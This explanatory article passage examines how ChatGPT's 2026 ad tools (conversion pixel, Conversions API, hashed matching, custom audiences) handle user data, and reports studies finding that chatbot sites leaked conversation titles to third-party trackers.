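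OpenAI's newer contract, the *Ad Tools Terms* (2026), published in November, bars advertisers from using its audience tools and related data to identify ChatGPT users or infer sensitive facts about them. But OpenAI would struggle to detect a company that privately drew such conclusions from its own website records.

### How OpenAI connects ads with purchases

OpenAI introduced two tools for measuring conversions in May, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Official* (2026) reported. One is a pixel, which in advertising means a piece of code that a company adds to its website to record what visitors do. The other, the Conversions API, sends similar information directly from the company's server. The pixel works like this:

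1. Nadia clicks an ad, and OpenAI adds a reference code to the address of the landing page.
2. The pixel saves the code in a cookie, a small file in her browser, for 30 days.
3. When she buys a meal kit, the pixel tells OpenAI about the purchase and can include the price and product.
4. OpenAI matches the purchase to her click and adds it to the advertiser's total.

If the code is missing, OpenAI can try to match the purchase in other ways. *Measurement Pixel*, OpenAI's technical guide, allows advertisers to send a customer's hashed email address, phone number and name. Hashing turns each item into a string of characters that is difficult to reverse. But the same email address always produces the same string, so OpenAI can hash the address on Nadia's ChatGPT account and check for a match. Hashing therefore protects her address if someone else intercepts the data, but OpenAI can still recognise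 her.

An optional feature automatically finds these details in forms on the advertiser's website. OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement* says that OpenAI may estimate some conversions it can't match, so the total in an advertiser's report isn't always a count of confirmed purchases.

For some advertisers, OpenAI can also count purchases that people make within a day of seeing an ad, even if they didn't click it. It reports purchases made without a click separately, as a total for each campaign.

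The pixel saves a second cookie for up to a year, containing a random number that identifies the browser on that website. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) describe another cookie, observed in Chrome on Android phones. They write that it could let OpenAI link people's activity on advertisers' websites to their ChatGPT accounts if they are logged in, or to device identifiers if they are logged out. They don't show that OpenAI does this.

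ChatGPT's ad settings are not described as stopping the tracking pixel on an advertiser's website. The website controls whether the pixel runs, and the pixel treats users as having consented unless the website signals otherwise or a refusal is already saved. OpenAI requires advertisers to get consent where it is legally necessary, so refusing cookies on the advertiser's site may be more effective than changing a setting in ChatGPT.

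OpenAI says it does not currently use pixel data to personalize ads for individual users. Advertisers can mark a purchase as off limits for personalization in case this changes, but purchases aren't marked by default and users can't mark them.

### Customer lists

Advertisers can also upload lists of current or potential customers, which OpenAI matches to ChatGPT users to create custom audiences. PPC Land's *OpenAI blocks ChatGPT ad audiences under 25,000 matched users* reported that observers first spotted the feature in mid-May and it appeared more widely in July.

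According to OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*, the lists can contain email addresses, phone numbers or Google's advertising IDs for Android devices. A company can show ads only to people on a list, exclude them, or change its bid for them. A meal-kit company that normally bids up to $3 per click could bid up to $6 for former customers.

OpenAI doesn't show advertisers which people on their uploaded lists it matched. It requires at least 25,000 matches before a company can use a list to target ads or adjust its bids, although companies can use smaller lists to exclude people. OpenAI usually deletes the uploaded file within 24 hours, but the audience made from it remains available.

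The terms bar advertisers from providing lists bought from data brokers or data on health, sexual orientation, immigration status, financial distress and other sensitive matters. They restrict OpenAI's own use less, allowing it to use the data advertisers provide for the "development, provision, and improvement" of its products, a much broader purpose than matching a customer list.

OpenAI advises advertisers to avoid custom audiences in the European Economic Area and Switzerland while personalization is unavailable there. This suggests that turning off "Personalize ads" would also keep a user out of custom audiences, but OpenAI doesn't confirm this in its help article for users.

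### Whether these tools fit the January promise

The newer tools are consistent with the wording of OpenAI's January promises to keep conversations private from advertisers and never to sell them user data. The tools mostly send data from advertisers to OpenAI, and advertisers get back campaign totals and the ability to target groups. OpenAI repeated both promises in an August post that also listed the pixel, the Conversions API and custom audiences among its improvements.

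Still, few people who read the January promise would have expected OpenAI to learn what they bought on other websites. OpenAI can now have both a user's conversation about dinner and a record of the meal kit they ordered afterwards. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026) reported that the US policy dated 30 April was the first in which OpenAI explicitly said it received such data.

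OpenAI has also expanded its stated purposes for using information from advertisers. Its May policy for the US included measuring and improving the effectiveness of ads, and its August policy for Europe added showing "more relevant ads". OpenAI's help article still describes advertisers' reports as "views and clicks" and doesn't mention customer lists among the information OpenAI uses to choose ads, so users who rely on it would miss much of what has changed.

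### Trackers from other companies

Researchers found a more direct privacy problem in May, outside ChatGPT's ad system. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) tested 42 chatbot websites for trackers, which are pieces of code that report users' activity to other companies. They created accounts, asked about the weather and then about a dentist in a particular neighbourhood, and switched between the two conversations while recording the data that left the browser.

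Twenty-one chatbots, including ChatGPT, sent conversation titles to outside trackers, and nine sent the user's exact words. ChatGPT sent conversation titles to Meta and the user's email address to Google, but the researchers did not find it sending full prompts to either. Some other chatbots sent both the title and the email address to the same company, which ChatGPT did not do.

Many trackers designed for ordinary websites collect the title of each page a person visits, such as "Men's Running Shoes" on a shop's website. This caused a problem on chatbot websites, where the page title may summarise a private conversation. ChatGPT, for example, generates the title from what the user asks.

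By the time Bekos and colleagues ran a second experiment to see how trackers obtained the titles, OpenAI had removed the trackers they had found on ChatGPT. The team confirmed the removal before submitting its paper. It tested only the web version, from one location in the eastern US and with tracking accepted, so its results don't show how many real users' titles reached Meta.

*Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study, found less exposure. It tested 20 chatbots with the prompt "pregnancy test near me". ChatGPT exposed an identifier for the conversation to an outside company, but not the prompt or keywords from it. The difference may be due to the method, because Jazlan and colleagues sent only one prompt and didn't switch between conversations. In the second experiment by Bekos and colleagues, switching between conversations exposed their titles on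 all nine chatbots.

OpenAI may have used the Meta and Google trackers to advertise its own products. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default* reported that OpenAI told users in a 30 April email that it was sharing limited data, such as cookie IDs and email addresses, to promote itself on services such as Instagram. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company did not share chat content. That statement is hard to reconcile with the titles Meta received the following month, even if OpenAI never intended to send them.

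Whether this broke the January promise depends on who counts as an advertiser. Meta received the titles as an advertising company, not as a business buying ads in ChatGPT, though most users would probably see little difference between the two.

Users can turn off this kind of sharing under "Marketing Privacy" in the "Data Controls" section of Settings, which is separate from "Ads controls". This affects OpenAI's ads on other services but not the ads in ChatGPT. Temporary Chats also offer some protection from outside trackers. When Jazlan and colleagues repeated their test in the private modes of ChatGPT and other chatbots, they found no prompts, conversation identifiers, names or email addresses being sent to outside companies.
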